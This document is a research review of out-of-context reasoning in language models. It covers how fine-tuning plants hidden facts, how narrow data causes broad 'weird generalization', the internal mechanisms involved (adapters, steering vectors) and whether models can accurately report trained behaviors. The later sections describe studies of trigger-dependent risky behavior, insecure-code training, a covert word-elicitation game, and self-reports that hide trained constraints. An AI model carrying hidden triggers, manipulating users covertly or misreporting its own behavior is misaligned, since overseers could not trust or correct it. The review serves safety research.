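The results of Mehri and Schütze, whose models had to extend the label "crab" from Paris to Munich, fit this explanation well. Across 70 relations, success on the new items correlated strongly with how easily a simple classifier could extract the original category, such as the continent, from the activations before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models, and was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the items were in pretraining text, and the numbers of training items and labels. The models' mistakes also fit the explanation. When a model wrongly gave Munich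 the animal that stood for Asia, for example, Asia was more likely to be among the classifier's top guesses for Munich than among the original model's answers.

So the models may infer a hidden fact mostly by attaching new words to distinctions they already make. The Ankara result seems to fit this explanation, since a model with a strong representation of Istanbul would attach the code to that. But the explanation doesn't easily account for how often models could predict the data without being able to explain it. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at questions about coins, parities and mixtures, although it predicted the training data no better. If linking to an existing concept were the whole explanation, a model that predicted well should usually be able to name the concept. "Reasoning" may be too strong a word for what happens during training, but the model did learn the one concept that fits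 thousands of separate examples, and then used it to answer questions it had never practiced.

### The comparison with examples in the prompt

GPT-3.5 did worse with the examples in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. This is the main evidence that the inference happens during training, but the gap varied by task. The prompted model essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. On parity, it could not even solve new sums like those in its examples. It beat the baseline on functions and mixtures, and it combined functions better than the fine-tuned models did. GPT-4o, a later model, identified cities from a prompt better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than fine-tuned models.

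The researchers chose tasks that would demonstrate inductive out-of-context reasoning, and this choice may have favored fine-tuning. They also didn't let the prompted model write out its reasoning. That restriction is fair for testing when the inference happens, because the fine-tuned models had to answer immediately too. But we can learn little from the result about how well a model could locate the city if it could write out its reasoning first.

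The argument that the inference happens during training also depends on recalled examples being no easier to use than examples written in the prompt. Fine-tuning might store the distances in a form that makes the final calculation easier. In that case, part of the inference would happen during training and the rest during the forward pass.

Prompting sometimes works better than fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. On the invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiments, the model answered questions in the reverse direction almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but was almost never right after fine-tuning. The researchers also replaced the words in a large set of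 facts about animals and objects with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes". The model was again better at drawing conclusions from several facts when they were in its prompt. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right in this dataset, perhaps because other facts about the same animal supported the answer.

In these tests, the documents stated the premises outright, and the model had to reverse one or combine two. The city and coin tasks require adding up weak evidence from many documents, and training may be better at that because every example can adjust the same weights. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It had models learn the rules of artificial languages from example strings, and fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language. However, the prompted results varied greatly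 between models, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the city and coin comparison, made mostly with GPT-3.5.

Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two methods. They had a model read the training documents and write down what followed from them, then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on the expanded data often did better than models with the documents in their prompt. Here the reasoning happens before the question is asked, but it is done in writing, so the final model only has to learn conclusions that are already in the data.

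### From behavior back to a description

Out-of-context reasoning can also involve inferring the likely explanation for an observation, which philosophers call abduction. Someone who sees a wet lawn may infer that it rained, although a sprinkler would explain it too. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots. Pangolin again answered in German, Albatross replied only "yes" or "no" and was always wrong, and Axolotl used words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors.

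The researchers then put a conversation in the prompt in which the assistant had behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked the model for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, up from 49 percent without any examples. GPT-4o showed no such increase for the other chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies in Axolotl's style. GPT-4o mini did not show the effect for any chatbot. The effect appeared in only one of six combinations of model and chatbot, which is weak evidence for a general ability.

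Another experiment also put the observations in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from about a third to more than 90 percent. A model previously trained on text about Axolotl used such words as often after four rounds as a model without that training did after seven. This resembles the film review experiment, where only the models trained on text about Pangolin learned to write in German for a reward.

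Imran and colleagues asked whether the model learned faster because it had inferred that it was Axolotl. The model called itself Axolotl more often after the first two rounds. But that rate then mostly fell while the behavior grew stronger, and by the sixth round the model called itself Axolotl less often than it had at the start. The model may have forgotten the earlier descriptions as training continued. The descriptions may also have made the behavior easier to learn without the model inferring its identity.

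They propose two mechanisms for how the model names Pangolin. The model might first represent a description, such as "replies in German", and then recall which chatbot it belongs to. Or training might have stored the name and the description so close together that German text activates both. They did not try this, but asking a question like "Which chatbot would not have written these replies?" could help distinguish the two mechanisms, because an association between German and Pangolin would not be enough on its own to answer it.

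### Broad changes from narrow data

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change how a model behaves in general. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated bird names. The models began to behave as if they lived in the 19th century, an effect Betley and colleagues called weird generalization. They found similar effects with other data. For example, models trained on harmless facts about a historical figure, none of which was enough to identify the person, could take on that figure's persona.

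The historical figure case resembles the hidden city case, in that many documents each supply a clue and the model ends up acting on the answer. The bird case is less clear, because the data do not imply that the speaker lives in the 19th century. A modern assistant interested in old bird books would give the same answers. The model settled on one explanation of the data and applied it well beyond birds, much as Huang and colleagues' models extended arbitrary pairings to new people.

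*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, were enough to produce some of these personas in three openly available models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Prompts containing the bird names, or data about German cities or Israeli dishes, did not produce the change seen after fine-tuning. For those datasets the change seems to depend on training, as it did for the hidden cities.

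Fine-tuning can change a model broadly in ways that don't follow from what the data suggest. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a researcher trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favorites and another to name teams from coastal states, using about a hundred examples for each. If the models inferred the views of a typical supporter, the southern one should have become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

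Both models moved away from the original on many of nine political questions, but in similar ways. Both supported abortion and supported gun rights more than the original did. When the researcher asked them to explain their more extreme answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense. The training may have taught them to express opinions, which the original model tended to disclaim, or made their answers noisier. With one model, one training run per region and nine questions, the study can't show that such inferences never happen. But without the second dataset, it would have been easy to read a political meaning into the southern model's answers.

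Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained or prompted three models to show one of 24 traits, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how the other traits changed. Some changes, which they call drift, occurred whichever trait they targeted. In one case, the model shifted back toward the version that existed before its developers made it an assistant. This kind of drift could explain why the two sports models changed alike.

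The remaining changes depended on the trait, and on average they were much smaller than the change in the trait itself. If models infer what kind of person would behave as the training examples do, traits that go together in people should also change together in models. Hunter and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, about 0.32, between the changes predicted from human psychology and those that followed fine-tuning. The changes in other models given the same training were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. Some effects went against the human pattern. For example, training for cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

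People are not very good at predicting these effects from the data. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to build thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected side effects. Machine learning researchers who were shown some of these datasets identified the behavior a dataset would cause in 63 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. The search favored effects that were hard to foresee, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict. A leading language model scored 86 percent on the same datasets, so they contained clues that the researchers missed.

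## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights, but the change that matters for out-of-context reasoning is sometimes very small. For some of the tasks with hidden values, adding a fixed vector to the activations in a single layer works about as well as fine-tuning. Combining a new fact with an old one seems to require a more complex change, because some part of the network has to store the new fact and other parts have to find and use it.

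### Adapters, steering vectors and the logit lens

Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activations separately. Both add their results to a vector for that token, usually written *h*, which goes on to the next layer. Unless fine-tuning alters the final output step, it can affect the reply only by changing *h*.

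Researchers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition to them. Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix W. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where A reduces *x* to a short list of *r* numbers and B expands these to full length again. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while an adapter with *r* = 64 contains only 512,000. The adapter adds this to the layer's output:

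BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ

Here aᵢ is a row of A and bᵢ is a column of B. Each number aᵢ·x measures how well the input matches the pattern aᵢ and determines how much of the direction bᵢ the adapter adds.

A steering vector is simpler, since researchers add the same direction *v* to the activations whatever the input:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers can calculate *v* by comparing a model's activations on two kinds of text, or train it as they would train weights. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that each term of the LoRA sum is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. An adapter therefore acts as an ordinary steering vector if its output barely changes between inputs. A steering vector can also be a permanent part of the model, because adding one is equivalent to changing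 a layer's bias, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes. The bias is a set of weights that the layer adds to its output regardless of the input.

The logit lens is a way to guess what such a vector means. At the end of a forward pass, the network multiplies *h* by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the network and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If these are mostly words about caution, adding the vector probably makes the model more cautious. If they make no sense, the vector may still have a meaning that becomes readable only after later layers process it.

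### One direction for every input

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined the internals of Google's Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning it on Treutlein and colleagues' hidden-city and hidden-function tasks. They also used a task in which a model learns to choose either risky or safe options and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

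Wang and colleagues first compared adapters in every layer with an adapter in the MLP of just one layer. On the risk task, one adapter around layer 22 did as well as adapters in every layer. On the cities and functions tasks, the model with adapters in every layer hardly generalized, while a model with a single adapter in the right layer had some ability to identify Tokyo and considerably more ability to describe the function 3x + 2. They suggest that a single adapter is less likely to overfit, that is, to learn details of the training examples that don't help elsewhere.

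To see what a single adapter adds, the researchers subtracted the layer's output without the adapter from its output with it. They did this for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They then compared all 780 pairs of the resulting 40 vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Its absolute value was almost always close to 1, so an adapter trained on distances to Tokyo pushes the activations along nearly the same line even when the text is about naval warfare.

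This is not quite the same as adding a constant vector, because cosine similarity ignores length, and with its sign also ignored, some of the vectors could have pointed in the opposite direction. So Wang and colleagues averaged the adapter's output into one vector and added that to the original model in place of the adapter. On the function task, the averaged vector also produced out-of-context reasoning, but less reliably and more weakly. Some of what the adapter learned was probably in how its output varied with the input.

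The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, without any adapter, and these did as well as the adapters or better on the risk, city and function tasks. For the risk task, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer. For the city and function tasks, they added it only at the tokens of the code name. The same vector is added each time a hidden city's code name appears, but it has no effect on prompts without that name, so it works more like a meaning attached to a new name than like a general change in the model's behavior.

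The logit lens made some of the vectors easy to interpret, but not others. For a model trained to choose safe options, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, along with "clarinet". For the model trained on Tokyo, the top ten included "teger", "URI" and "engender", which have no obvious connection to Japan.

The measurements on the Trafalgar passage come from adapters confined to one layer, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer in different ways. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports a related result from studying how often Llama-3.1-8B gives in to a cue in the prompt. The paper computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at one layer, using prompts without any cue. Adding this vector to the original model raised the rate of giving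 in from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random vector of about the same length left it at 0.18. Tripling the vector's strength didn't raise the rate further and made the model's answers less accurate. The result shows that an average shift in activations can reproduce much of what fine-tuning taught a model, although giving in to a cue isn't out-of-context reasoning.

### A concept the model already has

Wang and colleagues offer a "fuzzy hypothesis" that training finds a vector that moves the activations toward a concept the model already has. On this account, answers about food or countries improve because the parts of the network that deal with those subjects already respond to that concept. A reader proposed a similar explanation for the hidden functions, in which training links a new name to an existing concept.

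Mehri and Schütze found that their models extended the label "crab" from Paris to Munich, which supports the general idea. They trained all the weights, so the result isn't limited to small adapters. But it doesn't support the constant vector in particular, because the models had to attach a different label to each category.

An obvious way to make a code name stand for London is to average the activations from many mentions of London, subtract the activations for the code name, and add the difference wherever the code name appears. Wang and colleagues found that vectors calculated this way work well in early layers. The trained vectors had very low similarity to these calculated vectors, which suggests that training does something different. For functions, a trained vector was no closer to the calculated vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Training again from a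 different random starting point also gave a vector with little similarity to the first.

Training therefore can't be finding the one vector that represents the concept. The hypothesis could still be true if later layers respond to many different vectors in the same way. Each vector contains thousands of numbers, but later layers may respond to only a few combinations of them, so two trained vectors could share the small part that affects those layers and differ in everything else. Comparing activations several layers later could test this. If different training runs all lead to the same concept, their activations should become more alike in those layers.

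The hypothesis also remains untested on the hardest task. In that task, Gemma learned to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise, and then had to report that its behavior depended on a trigger. With either an adapter or a trained vector, Gemma made nearly perfect choices on new examples but was worse at reporting the trigger than before training. Since the adapters failed too, the result doesn't show whether a steering vector is too simple for the task.

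It is surprising that a vector could teach the choices, because the researchers added the same vector whether or not the trigger was present. Attention probably explains this. At each token, an attention head computes a query, which determines which earlier tokens the head copies information from. The added vector may change the last token's query so that the head copies information from the trigger whenever it is present. When Wang and colleagues restored the original model's queries for the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary, but it suggests how the same vector can have different effects depending on the prompt.

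### Training only the names

Adding a vector wherever a code name appears is close to giving the name a new embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, froze all the existing weights, and trained only the new tokens' embeddings. They trained them on yes-or-no questions, such as whether one token is smaller than another. Anything the models could then infer about the tokens had to rely on abilities they already had.

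The variety of the training data again made a large difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, reports an experiment in which the data stated only that the first token is smaller than the second, the second smaller than the third, and so on. These statements imply the whole order, but the models mostly learned that statements of this kind are true. When the order was reversed, Llama recognized the statement as false only 1 percent of the time.

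The models did better when the training data also contained false comparisons. Llama then judged 61 percent of comparisons correctly when the tokens were two places apart, and 90 percent when they were eight or nine places apart. A model that worked through the chain link by link should get worse with distance, because each link adds a chance of error. Shaki and colleagues suggest instead that training places the tokens along something like a number line, where distant points are easier to tell apart. People also compare numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are far apart. However, the extra training data included statements about distant pairs, such as that the last token is not smaller than the first, so the test doesn't isolate the ability to chain comparisons.

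The embeddings fit the idea of a number line. When averaged over ten training runs and plotted in two dimensions, they lay in order along a curve much like the one for the numbers 0 to 99. No single run showed this pattern, but the averaged embeddings worked about as well as those from individual runs, so the part the runs shared seems to have carried most of the useful information. A shared component could also explain why Wang and colleagues' vectors worked equally well despite looking so different, though that would need its own test.

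The published version concludes that the core of the reasoning happens during training. This is plausible for an ordering, which training can build into the embeddings so that the forward pass only has to compare two positions. It is less clear for equality, where Llama's accuracy fell from 57 percent for tokens two links apart to 45 percent for tokens four links apart. Guessing would give 50 percent.

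In the earlier version, Shaki and colleagues also argue that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is", because the models often answered correctly that if one token equals another, the reverse also holds. But the questions contained both tokens and needed only a yes-or-no answer. In the reversal curse experiments, the model had to supply the missing name, which is much harder if the weights link the two names in only one direction.

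### One mechanism for sound and unsound inferences

Steering vectors and embeddings explain how a model can learn one hidden fact about one name, but not why a model that has seen the cities and languages of a few people extends the pattern to other people. Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this, in which the same mechanism produces both the sensible and the arbitrary pairings their models learned.

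Some models even generalized from pairings that contradicted what they knew. When the researchers matched cities with the wrong languages, Gemma-2-9B usually ranked the intended language first among ten answers. But all five models did better with the correct pairings, and Qwen-2-7B did no better than chance with the wrong ones.

To find out why models make these inferences, Huang and colleagues studied a tiny network with one attention layer and no MLP. The network scores each possible answer by adding the strength of its link to the person and the strength of its link to the relation, such as "speaks". In a real transformer, the matrix that holds these links is the product of two separately trained matrices, called the output and value matrices. The researchers trained one version of the network this way and another that learned the product directly as a single matrix. Both versions can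 represent the same links, and both learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices answered correctly about people whose language the training data didn't state.

A case with two people shows the difference. The training data states that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It says nothing about Raul's language:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
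| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Any value of *x* fits the data, so what the network infers depends on which solution training reaches. With a single matrix, training tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Here the sum is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the network learns no link between Raul and French.

With two matrices, training favors the smallest nuclear norm. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, σ₁ and σ₂, which measure how strongly it acts along its independent directions. For a matrix of this size, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. The determinant here is x − 1, so

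(σ₁ + σ₂)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

If *x* is below 1, the right side equals 4 + (1 − x)². If *x* is above 1, it equals (1 + x)². The right side is therefore smallest at *x* = 1, where the nuclear norm is 2, compared with √5 (about 2.24) at *x* = 0. The network therefore fills in the missing link and predicts that Raul speaks French.

This happens because two identical rows need only one pattern, "Paris and French", which the network can apply to both people. Making Raul an exception would take a second pattern. The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the words mean. If the second column held a programming language instead, the network would predict that Raul programs in it.

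In the full theorem, the network only has to score the right answer above the wrong ones by a margin of at least 1 on the training data. If the data for each pairing gives both facts for *m* people and only the city for *k* others, then under some technical conditions the margin for the untaught answers is at least the smaller of √(m/k) and 1. When one person in five has both facts, as in the large models' training data, this bound is √(1/4) = 0.5. With a single matrix, the margin over the other languages is exactly zero. The guarantee depends on the ratio of *m* to *k* rather than on the total number of examples, which helps explain why a handful of people was enough for the large models.

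The result comes from a very simple network. The proof for the two-matrix version assumes a fixed attention pattern, and the network has no knowledge before training, so the result can't explain why the real language pairings were easier than the wrong ones. It also requires training data that gives both facts for some people, so it can't explain how a model that learns only where John Doe lives can output the language people speak there.

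### Storing a fact, finding it and using it

Feng and colleagues studied that problem in OLMo-7b, a model with 32 layers. Fine-tuning taught it new facts but gave no examples of their implications, which the model had to work out using what it already knew. The researchers sort the model's components into three groups by function, where a component is an attention head or MLP at a particular layer and token. Informative components store the new fact, upstream components process the prompt into the activations needed to recall it, and downstream components turn it into an answer.

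Their method for finding the informative components is to start with the original model and give one component C its fine-tuned weights:

I(C) = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

R measures how strongly the model favors the right answer, W_C is the component's original weights, and W′_C is its fine-tuned weights. A high score means the component's new weights are useful by themselves. To test whether a component is downstream, the researchers keep its original weights, give it the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model, and check whether its output now helps. A component is upstream if blocking its output does more damage when the later layers have been fine-tuned than when they haven't. Computing these scores exactly would be slow, so the researchers used an approximation.

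In one dataset, the new fact was the first step of the inference. For example, the model learned that "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and had to name the language people speak in his city. The model stored the fact mainly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the name. Components in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt, then mapped Tokyo to Japanese. In another dataset, the new fact was the second step. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of London and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge. Early and middle layers produced London from "Tower Bridge", and the late layers stored the new fact.

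If this is right, where fine-tuning stores a fact should affect what the model can do with it. Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing some layers during fine-tuning. The results are average ranks of the right answer, where 0 is best and the model without fine-tuning scored a little over 9:

| Frozen layers | Implication, new fact as first step | Implication, new fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
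| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

The model recalled the facts themselves perfectly in every row. It could therefore state a fact stored only in the late layers when asked directly, but mostly couldn't use it as the first step of an inference. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this problem by storing the fact in the earlier layers as well, since nothing in the training data indicates how the model will need it later.

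The upstream and downstream components must exist before the model is trained on the new fact. Feng and colleagues propose that they form during pretraining, when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already stored. The model could memorize the implication, but it can also learn to derive it from the stored fact, and it can then do the same with other facts. If so, the order of the training data should matter, because a model trained on the implications first has no stored fact to derive them from.

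To test this, the researchers invented a new kind of implication. Each city had an animal, such as a tiger for Tokyo, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Some copies of the model read all the "dax" sentences first, some read all the "wug" sentences first, and others read them mixed together. All of them learned the training sentences. Each copy then learned "dax" sentences about new people, and those that had read the "wug" sentences first were much worse at inferring the animals. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models. But even the copies that had read the "wug" sentences first improved slightly, which the proposed mechanism doesn't explain.

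A further experiment transferred the new ability from one model to another. The researchers took a model that had learned the "dax" facts, trained it on the implications, and added the resulting change in its weights to a second model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, so the change had done more than link each name to an animal. In a control that used the change from training on the implications alone, the rank was still 8.38. In the main experiment, the animals that matched the original cities also became more likely, so the first model had memorized some implications as well as learning how to derive them.

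The model often made these inferences only at certain learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. The researchers focused on the rates that worked. The map of components also comes from only one model. Still, the freezing experiment confirms the main division between early and late layers without relying on the approximate scores.

### Direct links and intermediate steps

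Huang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues study similar tasks, but their explanations differ on whether the model uses an intermediate fact, such as a person's city, to reach its answer. In the tiny network, Raul's name contributes directly to the score for French, without the network having to compute Paris first. In the experiment that moved weights between models, the answer changed with the person's city, so the computation must have used the city or something that stood in for it. A large model probably does both, since training on implications made it memorize some of them and derive others. The tiny network also trains on all its data together, so the theory can't explain the effect of training on facts before their implications.

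Some kinds of out-of-context reasoning still have no such explanation. Wang and colleagues' vectors suit cases where many examples point to one city, function or tendency, but a single vector is a poor way to store different facts about thousands of people. Feng and colleagues only tested combinations of one new fact with one the model already knew, while the question about Latent AI's assistant requires combining two new facts. Their model also only had to name something, whereas a model that has read about Pangolin has to use a stored statement about German to write its whole reply in German. None of these experiments traced how a model turns a description into behavior.

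## Models describing behavior they were trained into

A language model trained only on examples of a behavior can often describe that behavior, even though no training document does. Betley and colleagues reported this in January 2025. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could state that its code was insecure. The Pangolin experiments gave models a description and tested whether they acted on it, whereas here the model is trained on the behavior and has to produce the description, much as other models had to name a city after seeing only distances. A model's statement about how it behaves or would behave is called a behavioral self-report.

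### Three trained behaviors

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three settings from Betley and colleagues to look for the smallest change to a model that would still produce accurate self-reports. In the first setting, a model learns to make risky choices, such as taking a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. In the second, it learns to write insecure code, such as C programs with memory leaks. The third is a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has to get its conversation partner to say a particular word, here "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself or letting the partner work out what it is.

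The researchers then asked the models about themselves. Many questions allowed only a one-word answer, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code. Others asked for a number from 0 to 100. For the game, they asked the model to define the word it wanted the user to say, or to name a film with that word in the title. The results are the percentages of responses that described the trained behavior accurately:

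| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Rank-32 adapters in every layer | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| One vector extracted from the adapter | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| One vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A rank-1 adapter is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Replacing it with a vector of fixed strength lowered performance by at most nine percentage points, so the dependence on input mattered little.

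These scores come from the best-performing layer in each setting, and some of the questions were easy. One listed ten words, including "ring", and asked the model which it wanted the user to say. Another stated that the user had just said "Ring" and asked the model how it felt. The paper doesn't report how the models answered before training, though an ordinary assistant would presumably say it prefers safety and writes secure code.

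The vectors didn't transfer between domains. With a vector from the risk task, the coding model called its code insecure in 18 to 22 percent of responses. With a vector from the coding task, it described itself as risk-seeking in 10 or 11 percent. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own representation and suggest that the models may be adopting separate personas rather than developing one general self-awareness.

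The test doesn't quite support this. A model that has only the risk vector has not learned to write insecure code, so it would be right to call its code secure. The low scores show that the vectors don't share a general direction for bad behavior, but a model with a general ability to report on itself could produce the same scores. Vectors from the two domains were also nearly perpendicular, but this adds little evidence, because Wang and colleagues got dissimilar vectors even when they trained twice on the same function.

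### Reading a state or sharing a cause

A model trained on risky choices might call itself risk-seeking because part of its computation detects this tendency and produces the description from it. Alternatively, a single change from training might have two separate effects, making the model more likely to choose risky options and also more likely to describe itself as "risky". In the second case, the description is accurate but doesn't depend on the behavior.

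Betley and colleagues recognized that the reports and the behavior might be "two different effects of the same training data", a remark quoted in the post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. The post calls this causal bypassing, because the training causes the report without acting through the state that the report describes. For example, fine-tuning might store the fact that the model is risk-seeking. The model would then go on reporting a preference for risk even if it lost that preference.

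The results with single vectors fit the common-cause explanation well. Wang and colleagues added the same vector whether the prompt offered a choice or asked the model about itself. If the vector represents risk, it should favor the risky option in the first case and the word "risky" in the second. Among layers 20 to 29, the layers where training worked best also tended to produce vectors whose most likely tokens concerned risk or safety. And a model answering a question about its attitude to risk has no current choice between lotteries to observe.

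*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues' result. Lindsey inserted concepts into a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes report the insertion. He argues that if a steering vector is enough for a model to accurately report its attitude to risk, that ability probably comes at least partly from a similar introspective mechanism.

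The vector is part of the model's activations, so a model that puts it into words is, in a weak sense, reporting its own state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain that this sense is too weak because a model that classifies a review as positive also reads the answer from its activations, and nobody would call that introspection. For strong introspection, they require the model to represent something about its own representations, such as that an answer was a guess. The results with risk vectors can all be explained without this kind of representation.

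An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the model's behavior after training without changing how the vector affects its self-description. Researchers would find the components through which the vector affects choices, block them, and ask the model about its attitude to risk again. If the self-description depends on the model's actual tendency, it should change. If the behavior and the self-description merely share a cause, the model should still describe itself as risk-seeking while making safe choices. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bozoukov and colleagues ran this test.

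A simpler control is to ask the model about someone else. If training only made words about risk more likely, the model should also describe a stranger as risk-seeking. If only its description of itself changes, the simplest form of the common-cause explanation is wrong, although training could still have stored a fact about the assistant.

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* recommends changing a model's state in a way that could not plausibly produce the right words by another route. It gives the example of Lindsey's experiment, which used a vector for text in capital letters. The post argues that this vector alone should not make a model say that someone has tampered with it, because capital letters have nothing to do with tampering. One reader objected in the discussion that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about capitals, and that answering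 "yes" would let it do so. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model would name a concept whichever answer it gave, and got similar results. Nobody has found an equally good design for trained tendencies, where the training data and the right description concern the same thing.

### Behavior the model can't name

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, asked a model both about itself and about someone else. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from 900 of the model's own recipes, after a program had replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. Another version learned by reinforcement, with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients that a recipe left out. The prompts never mentioned a ban. The tests used 100 other dishes:

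| Test | Before training | Edited recipes | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five ingredients | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids | 0.48 of 5 | 0.16 of 5 | 0.07 of 5 |
| Includes at least one when listing what a chef would use | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

Training made the model follow the ban but also made it worse at naming the ingredients it avoided. The untrained model had no ban to report, so it scored 0.48 only because it happened to mention some of those ingredients. The drop after training shows that the model became less likely to name them even when the answer called for it. It also stopped naming them when describing what a professional chef would use. Agarwal concludes that the model learned to suppress certain words regardless of who is cooking, rather than learning a rule about its own recipes. Reinforcement probably harmed the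 model's self-reports more than training on edited recipes did, because the reward depended only on the absence of those words, while the edited recipes still contained plenty of ordinary cooking knowledge.

This suggests that a common cause of a model's behavior and its self-reports can make the self-reports more or less accurate. A push toward risk makes both the risky option and the word "risky" more likely. A push against the word "garlic" produces the right recipe but also keeps the model from describing its behavior correctly, since the description would need that word. Make Me Say may fall in between, because the model has to avoid the word "ring" while keeping the conversation close to it.

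Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the constraint, because it could predict its own recipes item by item. When asked which ingredients it would personally use, its predictions of whether each banned ingredient would appear were 87.8 percent accurate. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have been 77.4 percent accurate, and the best classifier trained on the model's activations reached 83.8 percent. But listing the ingredients for a dish is close to writing the recipe, so a model could do it correctly by behaving as usual, without knowing that it follows any rule. Some ingredients are also absent for ordinary reasons, since a Scandinavian salmon dish needs no soy sauce.

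The figures are also inconsistent. Garlic was absent from only 19 percent of the recipes used for this comparison, but a model that leaves all five ingredients out of about 90 percent of dishes must leave out garlic at least that often. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 87.8 percent figure may not describe the trained behavior.

Agarwal also added 20 examples, about 2 percent of the training data, in which the model named all five ingredients. The average number it named on the original question stayed at 0.16. When the question stated that the model had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, the share of answers naming at least one rose from 19 to 43 percent. The study covers one small model and one kind of constraint, and Agarwal doesn't claim that safety training has the same effect.

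Models also struggle to answer open questions about other trained behaviors. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many different habits into models and asked general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters named the habit less than 10 percent of the time, and the larger ones did no better. This is far below Bozoukov and colleagues' results, probably in part because a model choosing between "risk" and "safety" doesn't have to work out which of its habits the question is about.

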